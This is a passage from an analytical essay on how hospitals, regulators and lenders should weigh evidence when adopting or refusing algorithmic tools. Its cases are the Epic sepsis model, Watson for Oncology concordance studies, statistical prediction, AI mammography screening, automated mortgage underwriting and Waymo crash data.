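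Hospitals can have better reasons than status quo bias for keeping the first version. Switching takes work that may be beyond a small hospital. Mass General Brigham had to match the model's inputs to its own records and train it on about 250,000 past encounters. The first version also does fairly well in some places, reaching an AUROC of 0.84 in one of the four systems. And staff come to depend on a tool. Wong, Currey and colleagues wanted to run both versions silently side by side but could not, because the hospitals were relying on the alerts for patient care.

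STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* reports that the first version of Epic's model sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off. When doctors ignore the alerts, the hospital still appears to have a sepsis warning system, so its board may see no reason to look for a better one.

The reviewer can put the reversal question to these hospitals too. If a hospital had no sepsis model and could choose either version today, would it choose the first? If not, it should be able to explain what switching would require and when it expects to switch. It should also produce the same local test of its current version that it would require of a new tool, since a committee might refuse the second version for lack of local evidence while having none for the first.

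Hospitals need to repeat local tests because their mix of patients can change. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that alerts from the first version of the Epic sepsis model rose sharply at the start of the pandemic, even though the hospitals had fewer patients because they had cancelled planned operations. The mix of patients had changed. A hospital with good results from 2019 would have needed to test the model again in 2020, so the reviewer should ask when the hospital last checked its tool as well as what it found.

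## Checking what the evidence measures: Watson for Oncology

Researchers could check the Epic model's alerts within days, because a patient either developed sepsis or didn't. Advice on cancer treatment is much harder to check, since a treatment's effect on survival may take years to appear and nobody learns how the same patient would have done on a different one. IBM therefore promoted Watson for Oncology, its system for recommending cancer treatments, with a quicker measure called concordance, or how often a tool's recommendations agree with those of a group of experts. A hospital had to work out what concordance measured before it could judge whether the figure was high enough.

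### How the system worked

In 2012 IBM made a deal with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, a leading cancer hospital in New York, to train the system. Hospital staff entered a patient's details, and Watson listed possible treatments in green (recommended), orange (for consideration) or red (not recommended). Hospitals paid $200 to $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought.

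*IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* is a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, republished in Scientific American. It found that a couple of dozen Sloan Kettering doctors decided what Watson should recommend, even where the evidence was thin. IBM's marketing, by contrast, described a machine that found new insights in huge amounts of data. At one session, three oncologists and five IBM engineers discussed patients whose bladder cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon noted that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients. The radiation specialist said they didn't have a trial to support every decision, but they still had to give each option a colour.

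The doctors also trained Watson on example cases. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) reports that, according to internal IBM documents, one or two doctors trained it for each type of cancer, using invented patients that numbered from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. In a statement quoted in Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018), Sloan Kettering defended this choice by arguing that standards of care change so quickly that old records may not reflect the newest ones. That is a fair point, but Watson reproduced the preferences of Sloan Kettering's doctors, and neither kind of case taught it which patients lived longer.

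Watson also searched medical journals, but only for studies to display beside a recommendation that its training had already determined. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, sometimes saw Watson recommend a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for a patient whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, and support the advice with a study of patients whose cancer had reached them.

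The opinion of specialists who have treated thousands of patients can be valuable, especially for rare cancers, and Sloan Kettering's trainers said so openly. But some customers thought Watson offered something else. A surgeon at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida told patients that it was like "a worldwide consultation". The head of a New Jersey hospital group believed Watson held data on which treatments had worked best around the world. A committee that approved Watson based on such descriptions had not evaluated the actual product.

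MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston used IBM's Watson technology to build a separate adviser, the Oncology Expert Advisor, starting with one group of blood cancers. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures* (2017) reports that the hospital spent $62.1 million and that auditors found it had skirted purchasing rules. According to the trade magazine CIO, the hospital extended IBM's contract 12 times, widened the project to more cancers, and then switched to a records system that the adviser could not read. By September 2016 no doctor was using the adviser to treat patients, and the hospital shelved it.

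The auditors examined contracts and purchasing, and stated that their report was not an opinion on the science. A hospital could therefore cite MD Anderson as a warning about the cost of connecting such a system to its records, but not as evidence that Watson for Oncology gave bad advice. The medical marketing magazine MM&M reports that IBM defended the Houston system by saying that it had agreed with experts 90% of the time.

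### Agreement with local doctors

IBM's best-known result for Watson for Oncology came from Manipal Hospitals in Bengaluru, India. Manipal's tumour board, a group of 12 to 15 specialists who meet weekly, had already chosen treatments for 638 breast cancer patients. Researchers entered the same cases into Watson and compared its recommendations with the board's. The ASCO Post's *IBM Watson for Oncology Platform Shows High Degree of Concordance* reports the results the team presented in December 2016. Agreement was 90% overall, nearly 80% for cancers that had not spread to distant organs and 45% for those that had. It was 68% for triple-negative cancers, which have few treatment options, and 35% for cancers without high levels of a protein called HER2.

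These figures cannot all measure the same thing, because an overall rate can't be higher than both the rate for cancers that had spread and the rate for those that hadn't. The lower figures probably count only Watson's green options.

The full paper on the 638 cases, by Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues (2018), *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, put agreement at 93%. Four of its 11 authors were current or retired IBM employees. They counted agreement whenever the board's choice appeared among Watson's green or orange options. Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, a critique on his health informatics site, picked out two lower figures from the same paper:

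| What counts as agreement | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| **Green or orange option, after the board reconsidered its disagreements** | 93% |
| **Green or orange option, at the first comparison** | 73% |
| **Green option only, at the first comparison** | 46% |

The researchers went back to the board because some of its decisions were two years old and Watson could choose from newer treatments. But they asked the board to reconsider only the cases in which it had disagreed with Watson, so agreement could rise but not fall. It rose by about 128 cases. If the board had also reconsidered the 466 cases of agreement, and had moved away from Watson's options in one in ten of them, the final agreement rate would have been about 86%.

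Coiera found other problems. The paper did not report how many orange options Watson listed, and a long enough list will often contain the board's choice. The researchers left out four rare types of breast cancer that Watson had not been trained on. Two doctors read the patients' records and converted them into the inputs Watson needed, which may have been the harder part of the work. Nobody checked whether they would have coded the same case the same way.

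Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen, Denmark's leading hospital, tested Watson in 2017 on 31 virtual patients. Tupasela and Di Nucci (2020) report in *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision‑support system* that about 30% of the recommendations matched Danish best practice, about 30% were somewhat similar and 30% were completely different. A doctor they interviewed called the last group "seriously flawed". The hospital decided not to buy the system.

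The Danish match rate of about a third comes from only 31 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 50%. The Danish figure also seems to count only close matches, so the fairest comparison at Manipal may be the 46% rather than the 93%. If so, the two hospitals may have got fairly similar results and described them very differently.

### What agreement leaves out

A concordance figure compares Watson with the local doctors but doesn't measure whether either was right. Tupasela and Di Nucci set out four possibilities, which fit in a table:

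| | Local doctors choose good treatments | Local doctors choose poor treatments |
|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Watson confirms what the doctors already knew | Watson repeats the doctors' mistakes, and the figure reassures everyone |
| **Low agreement** | Patients suffer if the doctors follow Watson | Patients benefit if the doctors follow Watson |

A concordance study shows which row a hospital is in, but the effect on patients also depends on the column. Identifying the column requires evidence about how patients fare on each treatment.

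High agreement limits how much good the tool can do. If Watson agrees with a board on 93 patients out of 100, it can change the treatment of at most seven, for better or worse. At 33% agreement, it could change the treatment of 67. A company that sells a tool to expert hospitals as a source of better treatment therefore weakens its case by advertising near-perfect agreement. The tool could still save time. At Manipal, it produced a recommendation in a median of 40 seconds, while doctors took about 12 minutes even after they knew the cases well.

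A study in Thailand shows what a large number of disagreements can contain. Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system’s recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, paired Watson's recommendations with the treatments that doctors at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok had given. Of the 313 pairs, 166 were identical. The researchers hid the source of each treatment in the other 147 pairs and asked a panel of experienced oncologists at the hospital to judge them:

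| Panel's verdict | Pairs |
|---|---|
| **Doctors' treatment better** | 61 |
| **Watson's treatment better** | 37 |
| **Both acceptable, neither preferred** | 21 |
| **Both unacceptable** | 28 |

"Better" here means that the panel preferred one of two acceptable treatments or found only one acceptable. A simple concordance study would have counted all 147 pairs against Watson, although the panel thought its advice was better in a quarter of them. The panel rejected Watson's treatment in 75 of the 313 pairs (24%), but it also rejected the doctors' own treatment in 47 (15%), so local practice can't be assumed correct when judging Watson's advice.

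This design is better than counting agreement, but it has limits. IBM paid for the study, and the panel judged treatments by the hospital's own practice. That practice had changed since the doctors treated the patients, so the panel may have rejected some treatments only because they were out of date by 2019. The researchers also did not show the panel cases where Watson and the doctors chose the same treatment, so a poor choice they shared would have gone unnoticed.

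Few studies followed what happened to patients. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) is a retrospective study of 235 people with stomach cancer at a hospital in Qingdao, China. The treatment matched one of Watson's options in 54.5% of cases. Patients whose treatment matched survived for an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the others. On its face, this suggests that the local doctors should have followed Watson's advice more often.

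But the groups differed from the start. Among patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice, 21% had stage I or II cancer, compared with 8% of the others. Although the gap in survival remained after the researchers adjusted for stage, it is hard to credit Watson for it. In 55 of the 107 unmatched cases, the doctors had used SOX, a drug combination common in China that Watson did not offer. Earlier studies had found SOX about as safe and effective as the usual alternative, so using it is unlikely to have cut survival by nearly half. The study does not show that Watson was right, but it is a reason not to assume that the local doctors were.

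Coiera points out that for agreement to lead to benefit, doctors also have to change their decisions because of the tool, and the changes have to help patients. Suwanvecho and colleagues cite a study of difficult breast cancer cases in which doctors who consulted Watson changed 5% of their decisions, and the share that followed guidelines rose from 89% to 97%. This is evidence that the tool changes decisions. Following guidelines is still a process measure, but it is more closely connected to patients' survival than agreement with one hospital's doctors is.

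Concordance is more useful to a hospital that has no specialists. At UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia, which employed no cancer specialists, doctors followed Watson's suggestions almost every time. If those suggestions match the choices of good oncologists elsewhere, the doctors may be giving their patients advice close to a specialist's. The hospital would still need to know that it could obtain the drugs Watson suggests and that its staff entered cases correctly. Doctors who follow nearly every suggestion are also unlikely to catch a bad one.

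Researchers still rely on this measure. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 59 studies of systems that advise on cancer treatment. In the 26 studies of Watson, agreement ranged from 23.2% to 95.8%. More recent studies compare chatbots such as ChatGPT with tumour boards in the same way, several of them on only 10 or 20 patients. A hospital that receives such a figure today should ask who was right when the system and the doctors disagreed, as Rigshospitalet needed to in 2017.

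### Judging the Copenhagen refusal

When Rigshospitalet turned Watson down, IBM had published no scientific papers on how the system affected doctors or patients. The available studies were conference abstracts, and in all but one the researchers were paying customers, IBM staff or both. This was reason enough to decline a system that would carry a fee for each patient and advise on potentially fatal treatments.

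The Danish doctors, though, reportedly had different objections. They said Watson followed American guidelines and gave too much weight to American studies. The objection to the guidelines was sound if they meant treatments that Danish hospitals could not provide or that suited Danish patients less well. South Korean researchers, for example, had found that their national insurance did not cover the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer.

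The objection to American studies is harder to judge. The doctors trusted Nordic studies more because Nordic countries keep cancer registries covering the whole population, which avoid a weakness of studies that follow only the patients of certain hospitals. But a well-run randomised trial can reliably compare two drugs without a national registry, wherever it takes place. One doctor said that Europeans "completely discard" some studies that Americans treat as important. The doctors were judging evidence if they could name the flaws in those studies, but defending familiar practice if they discounted the studies mainly for being American.

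The equal-evidence test, which applies the same standard to the tool and to current practice, weakens the argument from low agreement. Watson reproduced the views of Sloan Kettering's doctors, so those doctors might also have disagreed with the Danes in many of the 31 cases. Few people would conclude that a leading cancer hospital was giving its patients seriously flawed treatment, and they would want to know which hospital's patients did better. Denmark's registries could have helped show how Danish patients did, but IBM had no comparable evidence for Watson.

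The refusal does better on the reversal test. If Rigshospitalet had already been using Watson, what it knew in 2017 would have been good reason to stop, because it would have been paying for advice that its doctors rejected about a third of the time, with no evidence that patients benefited. A more revealing test is whether the hospital would have bought a similar system trained on the preferences of a few Danish doctors, one that agreed with its own doctors 90% of the time but also had no evidence on survival. If so, its objection was to foreign advice rather than missing evidence.

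IBM offered to adapt Watson to local practice, but when Bumrungrad did so for some treatments, its doctors wondered why they needed a machine to repeat what they had just taught it. A Dutch company working with IBM told STAT that it did not care about concordance and wanted to know whether the system would challenge doctors' thinking. At an expert hospital, Watson's advice could improve treatment choices only where it disagreed with the doctors.

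The refusal was warranted because the lack of evidence on patients justified it, even if the doctors also preferred their own ways. Still, the hospital could have learned more from its pilot with little extra work. In about ten of the 31 cases, Watson's advice was completely different from the doctors'. An outside panel could have judged those cases without knowing which treatment came from Watson, and the doctors could have listed the study behind each of their own choices.

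### The 2018 documents

In July 2018 STAT published extracts from two internal presentations that Andrew Norden, then IBM Watson Health's deputy chief health officer, had given a year earlier. They described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one case, Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Bevacizumab carries a warning that it can cause fatal bleeding and that doctors should not give it to patients with serious bleeding.

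Sloan Kettering replied that it believed this recommendation came from a test of the system and did not concern a real patient. According to *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018), IBM said the report was neither accurate nor timely. The company said it had released 11 updates in the past year and that 230 hospitals were using its cancer and genomics products, which had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients.

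Morris wrote that no patients had been harmed. STAT reported only that the documents did not mention any harm. The difference matters because nobody had systematically followed the patients, and a death after a second-best treatment would have looked like any other death from cancer. On the other hand, doctors made the final decisions, and an oncologist would probably catch an obvious error such as the bevacizumab recommendation. The documents show that Watson sometimes gave dangerous advice, but not that it injured anyone.

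They also bear on the evidence hospitals had received. In one presentation, Norden told colleagues that the design of IBM's agreement studies left little chance of an unfavourable result. He also co-wrote the Manipal paper, which appeared a few months after he left IBM. A hospital in 2017 could not have read his slides, but it could have asked IBM how a study could have come out against Watson. If the full method had been available, it could also have noticed that the Manipal study sent only the disagreements back to the board.

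Some hospitals had adopted Watson for reasons as weak as any for refusing it. According to the slides, a doctor at Jupiter told IBM that the hospital had bought the system "for marketing" and in the hope that it would improve, but could not use it for most cases.

In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson Health business to Francisco Partners, an investment firm. The sale shows that the business disappointed IBM. Like the withdrawal of Sedasys, it is not evidence about patients, and it doesn't make a refusal in 2017 any better reasoned.

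### The parachute comparison

Norden publicly rejected the idea that IBM should have run a clinical trial before selling Watson, calling it "a no-brainer" to give doctors the best information. He pointed out that doctors accept many practices without randomised trials, and that nobody had run one on parachutes for paratroopers because their value was obvious.

His first point is correct and a fair reply to a hospital that demands a trial of every new tool but not of its existing methods. The comparison with parachutes fails because a parachute's effect is so large. Almost everyone who jumps from a plane survives with a working parachute and dies without one. The result appears within minutes and has no other plausible explanation, so a few jumps are enough to show that parachutes work.

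Watson's possible benefit to an expert hospital was much smaller. Suppose it changed 5% of treatment decisions, as in the breast cancer study, and that one in five of those changes saved a life. It would then save one patient in 100. If 60% of patients would otherwise survive for five years, 61% would survive with Watson. Detecting that difference reliably would take a trial with about 37,000 patients in each group. Nobody could detect a benefit or harm of that size by watching Watson at work.

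Those numbers also show that a trial of survival among all of a hospital's patients would be nearly impossible. The hospital could reasonably ask instead for a blinded comparison like the one in Bangkok, with judges from outside the hospital, or for a trial limited to the difficult cases in which Watson's recommendation differed from the doctors'.

Norden's own slides undercut his argument. He had told colleagues in June 2017 that sophisticated customers would want solid evidence on guideline compliance, costs and quality of care, and that Watson as designed was unlikely to improve any of them. He also warned that a rigorous study could be embarrassing or seriously damage the business, which a parachute maker would have no reason to fear.

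The comparison comes closest to working for a hospital like the one in Mongolia, where the benefit could have been much larger because the alternative to Watson was a generalist with little or no cancer training. If Watson had raised survival from 40% to 55%, a trial with about 170 patients in each group would probably have detected it. IBM could have looked for its strongest evidence by following patients at hospitals without specialists, instead of counting how often Watson agreed with specialists elsewhere.

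## Cases in which the sceptics were not borne out

Later evidence mostly supported the hospitals that declined Watson for Oncology or the first Epic sepsis model. It went largely against people who doubted statistical prediction in psychology and medicine, AI in breast screening, automated mortgage decisions and driverless taxis. To judge those doubters fairly, a reviewer has to consider when the evidence appeared as well as how strong it is.

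A refusal was *unwarranted from the start* if the institution ignored good evidence that already existed for the tool. It was *overtaken* if the institution had sound reasons at the time and better evidence arrived later. In the second case, the institution should change its decision, but the original decision was not a bad one. If it keeps refusing after the better evidence arrives, the refusal becomes unwarranted.

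### Clinicians and statistical prediction

In 1954 Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who also treated patients, published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He compared forecasts that clinicians made by judging the facts about a person with forecasts made by applying a formula or table, fixed in advance, to such facts. Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies, depending on how strictly he counted, on questions such as whether students would do well at university or prisoners would break parole. In all but one, the statistical forecasts were about as accurate as the clinicians' or more accurate.

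Most clinicians carried on as before. One objection was that a formula describes groups, while a clinician treats one person. This objection fails the equal-evidence test, because a clinician's experience also comes from treating other patients. A surgeon who tells a man that his operation usually succeeds is applying a group's results to him.

A better objection was that a clinician can notice something the formula leaves out. Meehl himself supplied the standard example. If a professor nearly always goes to the cinema on Tuesdays, a formula will predict that he will go this Tuesday, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg will predict that he won't. Such knowledge improves forecasts only if clinicians can tell real exceptions from imagined ones. Suppose a formula predicts relapse correctly for 70 patients out of 100, and a clinician reverses 20 of its predictions. If she picks those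 20 no better than at random, the formula was right about 14 of them on average and she is right about 6, so the total falls from 70 to 62. Reversing yes-or-no predictions helps only if the formula was wrong in more than half of the reversed cases.

By 1996 there was far more evidence. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl drew on 136 studies and found that formulas almost always did as well as clinicians or better. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis of research on health and behaviour, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the remaining half or so, the two performed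 about equally well.

Neither the clinicians' experience nor the type of task affected this result. Clinicians did relatively worse when the information included a clinical interview, where they might have expected to learn what a formula would miss.

These averages do not justify buying any particular formula. The first Epic sepsis model, also a formula, performed poorly at Michigan. Even when a formula and a clinician are equally accurate, a clinic may have good reasons to keep the clinician, such as patients' wishes or the work of entering data. A clinic can therefore be right to refuse one untested formula, even though a profession is wrong to refuse formulas in general.

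More recent work has found conditions in which people predict about as well as algorithms. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported that people recruited online predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial program that some American courts use. Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and got a similar result when participants learned after each guess whether it was correct. Without that feedback, which judges seldom get, the participants did worse than the algorithms.

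In 1954 it was reasonable to doubt Meehl's conclusion, since it rested on a few small studies of varying quality. The doubt was harder to defend by 1966, when Jack Sawyer reviewed 45 studies and reached a similar conclusion. Sawyer also found that clinicians' observations helped most when clinicians recorded them as ratings and a formula combined those ratings with the other data. A clinic that adopted this method would have kept its staff's insight and still improved its forecasts, so fear of losing human judgement was not a sufficient reason to reject it.

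By 2000, clinicians' blanket refusal to use statistical prediction was unwarranted. Grove and Meehl considered possible causes of this resistance, including self-protective ones such as fear of losing work and the threat to clinicians' view of their own skill. Algorithm aversion may also have contributed.

### AI in breast screening

Radiologists who distrust software for reading mammograms (X-rays of the breast) have a good precedent. Computer-aided detection, an older technology, marks suspicious areas on the image for the radiologist to look at again. The FDA approved the first such system in 1998, and Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, soon began paying extra for its use. By 2008 it was used in about three quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

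Large studies of routine practice came only after the software had spread. In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues reported on 222,135 women at 43 American facilities, seven of which had installed it. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about a fifth, but there was no clear increase in cancers found. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues compared about 496,000 mammograms read with the software and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way.

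The early doubters turned out to be right. Their caution was also warranted, because nobody had shown that radiologists in ordinary clinics found more cancers with the software. The equal-evidence test also applied to the American facilities that kept using the software, because they were used to it and received an extra payment each time they used it.

The newer systems learn what a cancer looks like from large numbers of past mammograms, instead of searching for features that programmers chose. In 2021, Karoline Freeman and colleagues at the University of Warwick published a review of these systems, commissioned by the UK National Screening Committee, which advises British governments on screening. None of the 12 studies they found had tested AI on women as they came for screening. In three large studies that used old images, 34 of 36 AI systems were less accurate than a single radiologist,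 and all 36 were less accurate than two radiologists deciding together, the usual practice in Britain. Five smaller studies favoured AI, but Freeman and colleagues judged them to be at high risk of bias. The committee decided that the evidence was insufficient.

That refusal was warranted. The committee compared the software with what British screening actually does, and the larger and better studies went against it.

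A Swedish trial has since supplied much of the missing evidence. In MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read the lower-risk images and two read the higher-risk ones, with the AI marking suspicious findings. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, published the final results in the *Lancet* in January. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next round or within two years. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts:

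| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| **Interval cancers** | 82 | 93 |
| **Interval cancers per 1,000 women** | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| **Sensitivity** | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| **Specificity** | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Earlier reports from the trial had shown that AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

Lund University describes the main result as 12% fewer interval cancers, but the trial did not prove a reduction. It was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a preset margin, in this case 20%. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial passed because the upper end is just below 1.20, but the interval also includes 1, so chance could explain the whole difference. Applied to the rate with two radiologists, the interval runs from about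 62 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women to about 32 more. If the true reduction is 12%, researchers would need roughly 590,000 women in each group to detect it reliably.

The 29% also needs careful interpretation. The sensitivities and interval cancers imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a gap of 76. Yet the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because the researchers assigned women at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers, but doctors had diagnosed about 65 more in the AI group by the end. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 50. Finding these extra cancers raises sensitivity whether or not it helps the women. Some would probably have appeared after the trial ended, and finding them early may have helped. Others might never have caused any trouble, in which case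 the women were treated unnecessarily.

The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* reports that the researchers want studies of later screening rounds and of cost. If the AI is finding cancers early, later rounds should find fewer in the women it screened. The researchers also stress that at least one radiologist must still read every image. Charities and public bodies paid for the trial, so the AI makers' interests are less of a concern than in much of the research on Watson.

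The strongest objection of 2021, that nobody had tested AI in a working screening programme, therefore no longer holds. A British committee could still point out that Sweden usually invites women every 18 to 24 months and Britain every three years. MASAI followed women for two years, so it cannot show how many cancers would appear in the third. A British trial is the right response, and in February 2025 the government announced one covering nearly 700,000 women. In the United States, usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so AI that replaces some second readings would save little work, and MASAI did not compare AI with a single radiologist.

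Neither objection justifies dismissing today's AI because older software failed. A clinic that does so in 2026 makes the same mistake as a hospital that rejects the second Epic sepsis model because of the first one's scores. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already begun using AI in screening, which they can do by adding software to their existing systems. A Swedish region with two readers and too few radiologists would now need a strong local reason to refuse, because the switching costs are low and the evidence comes from its own population.

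### Automated mortgage underwriting

Underwriting is deciding whether a borrower is likely enough to repay. Until the mid-1990s, people underwrote American home loans using written guidelines and their own judgement. In 1995 Freddie Mac, a company that Congress created to buy mortgages from lenders, introduced Loan Prospector, which estimates risk with a statistical model built on past mortgages. Fannie Mae, its larger rival, followed with a system of its own. According to Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006), systems of this kind handled about two thirds of American home mortgages by 2002.

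Automated mortgage underwriting was adopted quickly, despite widespread doubts. Gates, Waldron and Zorn (2003), in *Automated Underwriting*, recall that people asked whether the technology would work, raise costs or shut out borrowers on low incomes. Senator Carol Moseley Braun asked Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae for written assurances that it would be good for borrowers. Gates and colleagues, who worked at Freddie Mac, say it responded in 1996 by promising that the models would be more accurate than people, leave less room for discrimination and cut costs.

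In 1996 a reviewer would have had little more than those promises to go on, so the senator's caution was warranted. She asked the people who had the data to account for the system and did not demand that the companies abandon it.

Evidence came from a 2002 study by Susan Wharton Gates, Vanessa Perry and Peter Zorn. They took nearly 1,000 loans from a programme for lower-income borrowers, which human underwriters had assessed in 1993 and 1994, and ran the same loans through copies of the 1995 and 2000 versions of Loan Prospector. Then they checked which borrowers had fallen at least 90 days behind on payments by 2001. In this table, an arrears rate of 1 is the average for all the loans:

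| System's rating | Underwriter's rating | 1995 version: share of loans | 1995 version: arrears rate | 2000 version: share of loans | 2000 version: arrears rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accept** | Accept | 24.0% | 0.21 | 44.7% | 0.66 |
| **Accept** | Caution | 20.8% | 0.21 | 42.7% | 0.75 |
| **Caution** | Accept | 27.5% | 1.75 | 6.9% | 3.52 |
| **Caution** | Caution | 27.7% | 1.52 | 5.8% | 2.55 |

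The middle rows show the loans on which the system and the underwriters disagreed, and in both versions the system was right about them. Loans that it accepted against the underwriters' advice did about as well as loans that both accepted. Loans that it flagged and the underwriters accepted did worst of all. Most studies of Watson lacked this comparison, which shows which side was right when the two disagreed.

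In the same figures, loans the underwriters accepted had an arrears rate of about 1.03, and loans they flagged had a rate of about 0.96. The underwriters' own ratings therefore carried almost no information about who would fall behind. For the first version, the rates were 0.21 for acceptances and 1.63 for cautions.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to the underwriters. The sample included only approved loans, so it left out the applicants whom underwriters had turned away, perhaps rightly. It was also small, and Freddie Mac, which employed the researchers, owned both the data and the product. Inside Mortgage Finance noted that the study could matter to class-action lawsuits against Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which gave Freddie Mac another stake in the result. Outsiders could not repeat the test without the company's records.

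**Access to loans.** Some critics feared that the system would be tougher on poorer borrowers than people had been. They had a point about the first version, which accepted 45% of the loans in the sample, compared with 52% for the underwriters. The 2000 version accepted 87%. Gates and colleagues also ran all of Freddie Mac's 2002 applications through successive versions. The 1995 version would have accepted 51.7% of low- and moderate-income households and 70.3% of other households. The 2002 version would have accepted 83.4% and 90.3%, which narrowed the gap between the groups from about 19 percentage points to 7.

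However, a lender can raise its acceptance rate by lowering the pass mark, without predicting any better. More acceptances are not always good for borrowers, since a family that cannot keep up its payments may lose its home and savings. The repayment records end in 2002, after years of rising house prices, so the study could not show how the system would do when prices fell. They fell sharply a few years later, and in 2008 the government took control of both companies. That disaster had many causes. It shows that a lender with a good ranking of borrowers must still decide how much risk to accept, but it is not evidence that underwriters would have ranked borrowers better than the model did.

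Supporters of automation argued partly that people had treated applicants unfairly. A Federal Reserve Bank of Boston study had found that lenders rejected Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White applicants with similar finances. Automation reduces the scope for that kind of discrimination, but critics argued that it could introduce another. A model trained on past lending may repeat old inequalities. Income, savings and credit history also differ between groups, so a rule that treats everyone identically can still reject one group more often. *Perspectives on Credit Scoring and Fair Mortgage Lending*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, raised similar concerns about credit scoring.

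There was some evidence for the worry that credit scoring would be too rigid. Collins, Harvey and Nigro (2002), in *The Influence of Bureau Scores, Customized Scores and Judgmental Review*, studied the loan records of a bank that used its own scoring model. Applying the model strictly, with no allowance for an applicant's other strengths, led to more denials for low- and moderate-income households. Human underwriters could be rigid too. According to Credit Slips, they had often rejected applicants over one serious mark, while a statistical system can weigh that mark against everything else.

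Freddie Mac's figures do not settle the fairness question. Gates and colleagues ranked poorer and richer households separately by score. Among poorer households, 17.9% of the riskiest tenth fell into arrears, compared with 0.16% of the safest tenth. Among richer households, the rates were 15.1% and 0.03%. The model therefore ranked people well within each group, but these rates do not show whether a given score meant the same risk in both, which matters to an applicant turned away at the threshold.

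Critics also objected that the full model was secret. Gates and colleagues replied that the exact rules for manual underwriting were not public either. That reply works against someone who would keep manual underwriting because they think it is more open, but not against someone who wants both systems to be open.

The doubts about accuracy were warranted in 1995 but largely out of date by 2002, at least as far as outsiders could tell from Freddie Mac's own figures. The doubts about fairness needed different evidence, and a lender could not answer them in 2002 with a table of arrears. A reviewer who finds both doubts in the same refusal should judge them separately.

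### Driverless taxis

Waymo, a company that belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet, has carried paying passengers without a driver since 2020, starting in Phoenix. Cities considering its service now have two main sets of safety figures:

| | IIHS | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| **Driverless miles** | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | 271.3 million, to June 2026 |
| **Crashes that people would usually report to police** | 68% fewer | – |
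| **Crashes causing any injury** | 81% fewer | 82% fewer |
| **Crashes causing serious injury or death** | – | 95% fewer |

The IIHS figures come from *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that insurers fund. Waymo publishes the other figures, along with the data needed to reproduce them. Both sets compare Waymo's cars with human drivers over the same distance in the areas where Waymo operates.

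Robotaxi and human crash rates are hard to compare because robotaxi companies had to report even trivial scrapes, while about half of all crashes between ordinary drivers never reach the police. IIHS researchers therefore read the reports on 736 robotaxi crashes and kept the 22% they judged an ordinary driver would have reported. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo car with no human at the controls, whereas human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance.

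The conclusion would hold even if the researchers had wrongly discarded as many Waymo crashes as they kept. The total would then be 128, still about a third fewer than for human drivers. The result is less certain for individual cities. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where there was little driving to measure.

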